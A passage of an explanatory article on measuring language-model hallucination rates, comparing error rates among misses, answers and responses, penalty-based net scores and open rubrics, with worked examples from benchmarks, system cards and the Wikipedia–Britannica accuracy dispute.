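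The error rate among misses (wrong answers and abstentions) can differ greatly from the error rate among answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly. Its error rate among misses is 100%, but only 10% of its answers are wrong. Another model gets 2 right and 8 wrong and abstains on the other 90. Its error rate among misses is about 8%, but 80% of its answers are wrong.

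A model like the second one has topped the real ranking. Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate on the original version of AA-Omniscience, at 1%. It has a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and small models store few facts, so it probably got that score by declining to answer nearly everything.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains the metric well, saying that a high value "indicates overconfidence, not ignorance." Developers need this number to decide whether to train a model to admit ignorance more often, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

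### What abstentions hide

A miss does not always mean that the model didn't know the answer, because a model can abstain on a question it would have answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) nevertheless equates the two when it describes the metric, treating every wrong answer as a case in which the model should have declined.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) provide figures for checking the assumption in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested GPT-5-mini, apparently the name developers use for gpt-5-thinking-mini, on the SimpleQA questions, once with only the question in the prompt and once with an added instruction always to make its best guess. With that instruction, abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

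If the 21.8% is everything the model knows, and includes all that it got right without the instruction, the two-by-two table can be filled in:

| | Model knows | Model does not know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 16.0% | 20.8% | 36.8% |
| Abstains | 5.8% | 57.4% | 63.2% |
| Total | 21.8% | 78.2% | 100% |

Specificity is 57.4 ÷ 78.2, or 73% (coincidentally the same as sensitivity), so one minus specificity is 27%. The error rate among misses is 20.8 ÷ 84.0, or 25%. The assumption makes little difference for this model, because only about one abstention in eleven concealed a correct answer.

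In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right and about 30% wrong, and abstained on the remaining third. When told always to answer, it got 46% right, so more than a quarter of its abstentions seem to have been on questions it could have answered. Its error rate among misses, including abstentions, is 48%. If only the 54% of questions it missed when told always to answer count as unknown to it, the rate rises to 56%.

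The metric therefore makes models that abstain too readily look better at recognizing what they don't know, because their unnecessary abstentions enlarge the denominator. Some of the extra correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, which would make the true gap smaller. The effect is small for models that rarely abstain. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, abstained on about 1% of questions and scored 71% with or without the instruction.

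Partial answers also challenge the assumption. A model that gives the heating value of coal coke as 25 instead of 24.8 has missed the question, but its answer clearly reflects some information about coke.

### Reading 86% as "wrong 86% of the time"

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues listed it at 57%, with a score of 20 on their main index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It therefore got about 37% of the questions wrong, which works out to a hallucination rate of 86%.

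A reader who sees "hallucination rate: 86%" will naturally think that the model is wrong 86% of the time. That is impossible for a model that answered 57% of the questions correctly. Out of 1,000 questions:

- 570 got a correct answer;
- 370 got a wrong answer;
- 60 got a partial answer or an abstention.

The 370 wrong answers are 86% of the 430 misses, 37% of the 1,000 questions, and 39% of the 940 answers that were either right or wrong. Even if all 60 remaining responses were partial answers and counted as answers, the 39% would fall only to 37%.

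Unlike the other two rates, the 86% measures how often GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer when it lacked the full one. But users can't tell which questions GPT-5.5 lacks the full answer to, so they can't apply the 86% to any particular answer.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. It defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. These cannot both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

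### Where the rankings change

Readers can calculate the other two rates from Artificial Analysis's published numbers. Accuracy minus the index gives the percentage of questions answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46 on version 1.1, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly.

Artificial Analysis reports an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in its summary of the leading models. The model's accuracy *A*, in percent, must satisfy *A* − 0.11 × (100 − *A*) = 54, so it is about 59%, and the model answered about 5% of the questions wrongly.

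GPT-6 Astra is missing from that summary, so its figures have to come from the original version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the model's hallucination rate was 51% at the "max" reasoning setting. It gave the model index scores of 43 and 44 at the two settings just below max. If the model also scored about 43 at max, it got roughly 62% of the questions right and 19% wrong.

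The table adds three older models from the original paper by Jackson and colleagues. The published figures are rounded, so the calculated ones may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong, among questions | Wrong, among answers | Wrong, among misses | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% | 46 |
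| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | original | 62% | 19% | 24% | 51% | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |

Only rows from the same version are comparable, since version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

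Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon has much lower error rates on all three measures. Fable's hallucination rate is 69%, compared with 11% for Carbon. The gap is smaller but still large for someone reading an answer, since 24% of Fable's answers are wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's. On the original version, Fable and GPT-6 Astra have similar shares of wrong answers (26% and about 24%), although their hallucination rates are 22 points apart.

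The ranking of Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 depends on the denominator. Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, and it gave a wrong answer to fewer than half as many questions. But Haiku gave so few right answers that any answer it did give was at least as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5, and perhaps slightly more likely. GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5, but a smaller share of its answers were wrong (39%, compared with 56%). A buyer who looked only at the hallucination rate would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's newer model was less reliable.

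Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It is not among the top three on the index, so its score there is at most 46 and its accuracy is below 50%. A user who wants answers might prefer Carbon even though Argon guesses less.

The size of an improvement also depends on the denominator. Artificial Analysis announced that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a hallucination rate of 92%, and put Astra's accuracy 4 points higher. On the estimate above, Sol would have answered about 39% of all questions asked wrongly, so the claim of a halving also holds with that denominator. As a share of questions answered, wrong answers fall from about 40% to 24%, a drop of about two-fifths.

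### Scores that subtract wrong answers

Most benchmarks publish only accuracy, *c* ÷ (*c* + *i* + *p* + *a*), which treats a wrong answer and an abstention as equally bad. Under that rule, a model should always guess. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses, and no chance if it says "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this scoring makes factual errors persist. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so a method that makes a model admit ignorance looks worse if the model then makes fewer lucky guesses. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know." The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual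 errors earns 5 or 6.

The remedy is old and familiar from school exams: take points away for wrong answers. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with a probability *q* of being right earns on average *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) by answering. This is above zero only if

*q* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

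Anthropic's *net score*, which Kalai and colleagues take from the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, sets the penalty at 1, so it equals correct answers minus incorrect ones. The AA-Omniscience index uses the same formula on a scale from −100 to 100, and Artificial Analysis renamed it "net score" in version 1.1. On OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51, although o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

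A model that never answers gets a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have ranked fourth of the 36 they first tested, but they consider this a rare problem in practice because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The problem has shrunk as the leading models have moved far above zero. A net score also doesn't show how many answers were right or wrong. A model with 50 of each gets the same zero as one that never answers, though few users would consider the two interchangeable.

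### Whose penalty?

A penalty of 1 makes sense if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be roughly true for a pub quiz team, but the penalty is far too lenient for a nurse checking a dose and probably too strict for a novelist who wants a plausible lead to look up later. Kalai and colleagues concede that the resulting 50% threshold is "not uniformly appropriate." In their example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator.

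For some pairs of models the size of the penalty hardly matters. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini beats o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.04, because o4-mini's two extra correct answers per hundred came with 49 extra wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are a different matter:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 68 | 59 |
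| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 (net score) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

The lines cross at a penalty of about 0.54. Fable is the better choice for users who consider a wrong answer a minor nuisance, and Carbon is better for those who consider it a serious problem. The published ranking puts Carbon first because Artificial Analysis chose a penalty of 1.

A benchmark's designers also can't solve this by finding the true penalty. OpenAI calls that impractical in the 2025 version of the same paper, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The paper adds that if the threshold is unstated, no single model will be best in general unless it is always right.

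The reply is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an *open rubric*. The prompt might say that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Testers then repeat the questions with other penalties. The values can be arbitrary because the test measures whether the model adjusts to the stated penalty. One model could then be the best at every penalty, by guessing more when the penalty is low and abstaining more as it rises.

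Telling models to guess can reverse their ranking. Without instructions, o4-mini got 20.6% of SimpleQA questions right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%, because its earlier deficit had come from abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces errors. The method was a simple consistency check: a model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. They tried it on four models, with the following scores out of 100 before and after adding the check:

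| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to always answer | Net score, told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy when no rule was stated, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it, but it helped on both measures once the rule was stated. The comparison at zero penalty is slightly generous, because in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. An ordinary net score would also have favored the check for all four models, without changing the prompts. The stronger argument for open rubrics is that they let evaluators measure accuracy and caution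 on the same questions without rewarding one at the expense of the other.

Stated penalties work only as far as models follow them. Telling GPT-5 the rule raised its net score from 5 to 18, so it became more careful. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were much too confident even when the prompt stated the penalty for a mistake.

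A more basic limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. An open rubric measures how well a model adjusts to stated stakes. It doesn't measure how often the model is wrong when someone just types a question, or whether it can tell unprompted that an elevator's weight limit matters more than an acronym. Both still require a closed test, whose designer must either choose a penalty or publish the counts of correct, wrong, partial and abstaining responses so that readers can apply their own.

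## From errors per claim to errors per response

A response contains an error if any of its claims is false, so the response-level error rate is usually higher than the claim-level rate. How much higher depends on how many claims the responses contain and whether the errors are spread across many responses or concentrated in a few.

### The lowest and highest possible rates

Suppose every response contains *n* claims and a share *p* of all claims is false. A response with any errors has at least one and at most *n*. If no two errors fall in the same response, the response-level rate is *n* × *p*. If errors fill whole responses, so that a response is either entirely false or entirely true, the rate is only *p*. So:

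*p* ≤ response-level error rate ≤ *np* (or 100%, if *np* is larger)

If a model makes 20 claims in each response and 1% of its claims are false, 1,000 responses contain 20,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The share of responses with at least one false claim could be as high as 20%, if each false claim is in a different response, or as low as 1%, if 10 responses consist entirely of false claims.

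A common assumption is that errors are *independent*, meaning that one false claim in a response makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a claim is true is 1 − *p*, the chance that all *n* are true is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With the same numbers, 0.99 to the 20th power is 0.82, so 18% of responses contain an error. The table shows how the three figures grow as responses get longer when 1% of claims are false.

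| Claims per response | Lowest possible rate | Rate if errors are independent | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 20% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 100% |

These formulas let a reader estimate one rate from the other. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of medical consultations and found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.5%. The sentences came from 450 notes of about 29 sentences each, so there were on average 0.42 faulty sentences per note. At most 42% of the notes contained a hallucination, or about 35% if the errors were independent. The doctors rated 84 of the 191 as major, so at most 19% of the notes had a major one. A clinic manager who reads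 "1.5%" would probably form a very different impression of the software than a doctor who has to sign the notes.

### Why errors bunch together

Errors in one response often share a cause. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of its biography will be about the wrong person. It may also accept a false premise and base several claims on it. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* includes a question about how the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, so any description of the procedure will contain several invented claims. Splitting a single mistake into several claims also produces multiple errors in one response.

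Errors also bunch when some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose a model makes no errors on 95% of prompts but gets one claim in five wrong on the hard 5%. The overall claim-level rate is 1%. With 20 claims per response, nearly every response to a hard prompt contains an error, so the response-level rate is 4.9%, far below the 18% that the formula gives from the overall rate.

The legal study, from August 2026, gives enough detail to test the independence formula on real answers. It covers eight systems, each of which pairs a language model with a retriever, which looks up relevant passages of law. The retriever is either BM25, which matches keywords, or E5, which matches by meaning. The systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR and 168 about a national civil code. A claim counts as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or does not support it, and the study lists how many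 answers contained no such claims, one, two and so on. The predictions in the table below come from those counts and the average number of claims per answer, with a rough allowance for differences in answer length.

| System | Law | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with one, if independent | Answers with one, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 + GPT-4 | GDPR | 6.9 | 3.2% | 20% | 20% |
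| BM25 + GPT-4 | GDPR | 13.5 | 3.1% | 33% | 31% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.9% | 27% | 20% |
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | Civil code | 6.1 | 15.0% | 60% | 46% |

The formula works well for both GPT-4 systems and badly for the other two. Only 3 of the 30 faulty answers from E5 with GPT-4 contained more than one hallucinated claim, compared with 44 of the 77 from BM25 with Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Part of the reason seems to be that the questions varied so much in difficulty for the Llama3-8B system. On the civil code, it hallucinated in 26% of its answers to questions typical of legal experts and 80% of its answers to those typical of ordinary citizens.

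The share of faulty answers depends heavily on answer length. GPT-4 had nearly the same claim-level error rate with either retriever, but it made about twice as many claims with BM25 as with E5, and its share of faulty answers rose from 20% to 31%. GPT-5 with BM25 had a much lower claim-level error rate than GPT-4 with E5, but its answers contained more than twice as many claims, so both gave 30 faulty answers out of 149.

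The study's strict rates, which are supposed to count only contradicted claims, are harder to use this way. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict claim-level rate is 6.1% and the overall rate is 1.2%. If the strict count covers a subset of the same claims, it can't exceed the overall count, so the two rates probably come from different comparisons.

### Effective sample size

Bunching also makes a claim-level rate less precise than the number of claims suggests. If a model confuses two people and gets 15 claims wrong as a result, a tester has learned about one confusion, not 15 separate ones. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision:

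effective sample size = number of claims ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between errors on different claims in the same response. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if every response is either entirely true or entirely false.

Suppose a tester checks 100 responses of 20 claims each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The 2,000 claims give about as much precision as 690 independent claims (2,000 ÷ 2.9). If 1% of the claims are false, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if the claims were independent. Adding responses narrows the margin more than lengthening them does. Doubling the length to 40 claims raises the effective sample size only to about 820, while doubling the number of responses raises it to about 1,380.

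The legal study's published standard deviations show how much precision can be lost. BM25 with Llama3-8B made about 1,025 claims about the civil code, but its average error rate is only as precise as one from about 370 independent claims. E5 with GPT-4 made almost the same number of claims about the GDPR, and its average is as precise as one from about 885 independent claims. Any comparison of two models that treats each claim as an independent observation will therefore overstate its certainty, by a different amount for each model.

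Response-level rates avoid this problem because each response counts once, but they are based on fewer observations. With 149 responses and an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is more than 6 percentage points.

### Pooled rates and average rates

When responses differ in length, there are two ways to calculate a claim-level rate. A *pooled* rate divides all false claims by all claims. An *average* rate takes the share of false claims in each response and averages those shares, so short and long responses count equally. If one response has 2 claims, one of them false, and another has 18 claims, all true, the pooled rate is 1 in 20, or 5%, and the average rate is 25%.

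The legal study's published claim-level rates appear to be averages across responses, although its definition, the share of all generated claims that are hallucinated, suggests a pooled rate. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the study reports 1.5%, but its counts of hallucinated claims give a pooled rate of 1.9%, so the longer answers must have had more errors per claim. For BM25 with Llama3-8B on the civil code, the average is 17.9% and the pooled rate is 15.0%, so the shorter answers had more errors per claim.

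Of the two limits given earlier, the upper one requires the pooled rate, because only that rate, multiplied by the average number of claims per response, gives the number of errors per response. The lower one requires the average rate, because the pooled rate can be higher than the response-level rate. For example, if one response contains 100 false claims and nine others contain one true claim each, 92% of claims are false but only 10% of responses contain an error.

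### GPT-5 on ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI compared both error rates on ChatGPT traffic for two pairs of models: gpt-5-main, the fast version that answers most questions, with the older GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking with o3. Its chart also gives the average number of correct claims per response. The last two rows are derived using these averages and assume that the claim-level rates are pooled.

| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
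|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a minor or major error | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| All claims per response (calculated) | 7.8 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| False claims per response (calculated) | 1.01 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.34 |

From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the share of claims that were false fell by 26%, and the share of responses with a major error fell by 44%. The second drop is larger partly because gpt-5-main's responses contain about 16% fewer claims, so each response has fewer chances to include an error. Combined with the lower error rate per claim, this reduces false claims per response by 38%.

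The remaining difference must come from how severe the errors are or how they are spread across responses. OpenAI counts minor errors in the claim-level rate but not in the response-level rate. If a smaller share of gpt-5-main's errors were major, or if its major errors were concentrated in fewer responses, the response-level rate would fall further than the number of false claims. The published figures aren't detailed enough to tell these explanations apart.

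Counting only major errors also removes the lower limit on the response-level rate. A model could make a minor error in every response and still have a rate of zero if it never made a major one. The 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking is therefore the share of responses with at least one major error. At 0.34 false claims per response, the share with any false claim could be as high as 34%, and it would be about 29% if errors were independent. Whether this larger share matters depends on what OpenAI's grader counts as minor. A wrong middle initial is usually harmless, but it could matter to a user who copies it onto a legal form.

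The upper limit is still valid, because a response with a major error has at least one error. It can also be used in reverse to estimate the length of responses. Lyubimova's second-hand account of the GPT-5.2 results gives error rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. The average response must then have contained at least about seven claims, because with fewer, there would not have been enough false claims for 5.8% of responses to contain one.

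### GPT-5.5: better claims, almost the same responses

The response-level rate can also improve much less than the claim-level rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, which makes them harder than typical traffic. According to the card, GPT-5.5's individual claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct", while the share of responses with an error fell by only 3%. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

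The wording about claims can't be literal if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a 23% increase would then push the share above 100%. OpenAI most likely meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false. In its announcement of GPT-5.4, the previous model, it said that claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and responses 18% less likely to contain any errors. But GPT-5.4's accuracy could have been below 81% on these difficult prompts, and the literal reading would then describe a far larger improvement. If accuracy rose from 75% to 92%, for example, the share of false claims would have fallen by about two-thirds.

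An example with invented starting figures shows how extra claims can use up the gain. Suppose GPT-5.4 got 5% of its claims wrong and made 10 claims per response. With independent errors, 40.1% of its responses would contain at least one. A 23% reduction lowers the claim-level rate to 3.85%. What happens to the response-level rate then depends on length:

| Claims per response | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate | Change from 40.1% |
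|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.85% | 32.5% | 19% lower |
| 12.5 | 3.85% | 38.8% | 3% lower |
| 13.1 | 3.85% | 40.1% | none |

Making responses a quarter longer is enough to turn a 23% improvement per claim into a 3% improvement per response, which matches the published figures.

Such a gap can also arise without extra claims, because when most responses contain several errors, removing some of them leaves many responses with at least one. Suppose a model continues to make 10 claims per response but reduces its claim-level error rate from 15% to 10%. If errors are independent, its response-level rate falls from 80% to 65%. The claim-level rate has fallen by 33% and the response-level rate by 19%, which is very close to what OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. The same effect probably explains some, but not all, of GPT-5.5's gap. Starting from 15%, a 23% reduction in false claims would still lower the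 response-level rate by 12% with 10 claims per response.

*GPT 5.5*, a newsletter commentary on the system card, points out that more claims mean a greater chance that at least one is false, and concludes that it is unclear whether the model improved in general. The model clearly improved per claim, but whether it is better overall depends on how useful the additional claims are to the user, which neither rate measures.

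OpenAI has since reported the two rates inconsistently. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and its card for GPT-6 Astra (September) give the response-level rate but no claim-level rate. They also give a new measure, whether the model repeats the specific error a user had flagged. Each prompt has one flagged error, so extra claims about other matters don't affect this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

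OpenAI kept reporting both rates for the models that handle everyday chats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports them on three sets of difficult prompts, and its *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, uses the same sets. The update says the new version of Sol reduced "factual error rates by roughly 60%" on all three, but doesn't specify which rate. The two rates can fall by different amounts. If each response contains 10 claims and errors are independent, cutting the rate of false claims by 60%, from 10% to 4%, lowers the response-level rate by 49%.

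### Lesions and patients

Radiologists have to make a similar choice when they report how well a scan finds tumors or polyps, because one patient can have several. *Per-lesion* sensitivity is the share of all lesions that the scan finds. *Per-patient* sensitivity is the share of patients with at least one lesion whom the scan identifies. *Accuracy of CT Colonography for Detection of Large Adenomas and Cancers* (C. Daniel Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compared CT scans of the colon with colonoscopy in about 2,500 people without symptoms. For growths of at least 10 millimeters, sensitivity was 84% per lesion and 90% per patient.

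The per-patient detection rate can be higher than the per-polyp rate because a patient with two large polyps counts as identified even if the scan shows only one of them. Grouping by patient has the opposite effect on false alarms, because a single harmless fold that looks like a polyp makes the whole scan a false positive. The response-level error rate works like the false-alarm rate, since one false claim makes the whole response count as wrong.

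The more useful unit depends on what the doctor does next. A patient with a suspicious scan goes on to a colonoscopy, which examines the entire colon and may well find a second polyp that the scan missed, so the per-patient figure suits screening. A surgeon who plans to remove tumors from a liver needs to know about each one, so a scan that finds only two out of three has failed in an important way. Similarly, an editor who sends back any article with a factual error needs the response-level rate, while the claim-level rate is more useful to a reader who wants only one date from a long answer.

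### Errors per article: Wikipedia and Britannica

Counting errors per document caused a public dispute long before ChatGPT. In December 2005 the journal *Nature* published Jim Giles's *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a comparison of science articles in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. *Nature* sent pairs of articles to experts without telling them which encyclopedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The experts found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misunderstandings of important concepts.

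*Nature* reported that Wikipedia came close to Britannica in accuracy. Britannica replied in March 2006, in *Fatally Flawed*, that the figures showed the opposite, since Wikipedia had about a third more inaccuracies. Both descriptions fit the data, because the two tied on serious errors but Britannica had clearly fewer errors overall. A model's standing can likewise change when a tester leaves out minor errors.

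Britannica also objected that some reviewers had received excerpts or combinations of several Britannica articles rather than a complete entry, so they could have marked something as missing that Britannica had covered elsewhere. It added that *Nature* had not checked the reviewers' criticisms, and that many of the errors attributed to Britannica were omissions, while Wikipedia's were more often false statements. *Nature* refused to retract the article. It answered that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias in some cases, and that the reviewers' mistakes would not have favored either one because they didn't know which was which.

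Blind review answers the charge of reviewer bias well, but it only partly answers the charge about excerpts. *Nature* could still have put one encyclopedia at a disadvantage by cutting its articles more often or in worse places. The omissions are a deeper problem because an omission is not a claim, so a combined count of omissions and false statements can't be converted into an error rate per claim. An average per article also doesn't account for length. Longer articles have more opportunities for false statements, and shorter ones have more opportunities for omissions.

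### Do response-level rates punish long, useful answers?

People often complain that response-level rates make a thorough model look worse than a terse one, and the arithmetic bears this out. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, 4.9% of responses with 5 claims will contain at least one error, compared with 18% of responses with 20 claims. People who make this complaint also assume that the longer answers are more useful, which OpenAI's health tests can help to check.

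HealthBench scores responses to health questions against a list of criteria. Longer responses have more opportunities to meet those criteria, so length raises the score much as it raises the response-level error rate. OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much the score rises with length, and now subtracts that amount. On the main version of the test, a response loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and shorter responses gain points at the same rate.

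| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the adjustment and the lowest after it. Its responses are about 1,300 characters longer than GPT-5's. OpenAI estimates that this extra length should add about 8 points, but GPT-5.1 scores only 1 point higher. If a response-level error rate had made GPT-5.1 look worse than GPT-5 because of its length, health users who chose GPT-5 for that reason would have given up only that 1 point.

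GPT-5.5 is a better case for the complaint. On HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' use, its responses are about 500 characters longer than GPT-5.4's and score 5.3 points higher, and length explains only about 1.5 of those points. Its longer answers were better, at least in medicine, so the 3% fall in responses with an error probably understates how much the model improved. But answers can improve without getting longer. GPT-5.6 Sol's responses on the same test are about 600 characters shorter than GPT-5.5's and score 8.7 points higher after adjusting for length.

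HealthBench measures quality on different prompts from those used for the error rates, so this evidence is indirect. A tester could also adjust the response-level error rate by estimating what it would be if every model made the same number of claims. In the GPT-5.5 example with invented figures, comparing both models at 10 claims gives response-level error rates of 40.1% and 32.5%. The adjusted rate is a fairer measure of what the models know. However, OpenAI's straight-line correction wouldn't work, because each additional claim raises the response-level rate by less than the one before. The independence formula would correct too much for a model whose errors cluster in the same responses.

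The adjusted rate also describes responses that nobody received. In the same example, the actual responses went from 9.5 true claims and 0.50 false ones to 12.0 true claims and 0.48 false ones. Someone reading to learn gets more correct information without more errors. Someone who must check every statement before passing the answer on has a quarter more to check and almost the same chance of finding a mistake.

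## Errors per conversation, per task and per user

Conversations usually include more than one response and may include 20, so even a low error rate per response can leave most conversations with at least one error. Suppose 5% of a model's responses contain a factual error. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 responses is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the user catches four in five errors, 1% of responses contain an error that the user misses, and the chance of at least one missed error in 20 responses is 18%.

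| Responses | Average number with an error | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one that the user misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 63% |

The chance that a conversation contains at least one error becomes less informative as conversations get longer. In a conversation of 100 responses, it is above 99% both for a model that errs in 5% of responses and for one that errs in 10%. The average number of errors per conversation still distinguishes the two models, because the second makes twice as many.

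The 18% also depends on how the user spreads the checking. A user who checks everything in four conversations out of five and nothing in the fifth still catches four errors in five. But only 13% of conversations then contain a missed error, because the misses are concentrated in the unchecked ones.

### From errors in a conversation to failed tasks

The task-level error rate counts only tasks whose result is wrong because of a factual error, so it is neither 64% nor 18%. Many errors never reach the result. If the curator writing the Hubble panel receives 20 responses but uses facts from only six, the chance that a missed error appears on the panel is about 6%.

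An early error can also cause later ones. If the model's first response gives 2011 as the year of the last repair visit, later responses may use that date to calculate how long Hubble has run without repairs, or to build a timeline. These later errors increase the average number of errors per conversation but not the chance of at least one, because the conversation already contains an error. If some of the measured 5% are consequences of earlier errors, the chance of a first error in any response is below 5%, and the 64% estimate is too high.

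A task-level rate therefore needs a rule for tracing a failure to a fact. One workable procedure is:

1. Before the test, write down what would make a result acceptable, and then mark each task as passed or failed.
2. For each failed task, list the false claims that the model made along the way.
3. Correct all of them, redo the later steps that relied on them, and change nothing else.
4. If the result is now acceptable, count the failure as a factual one.

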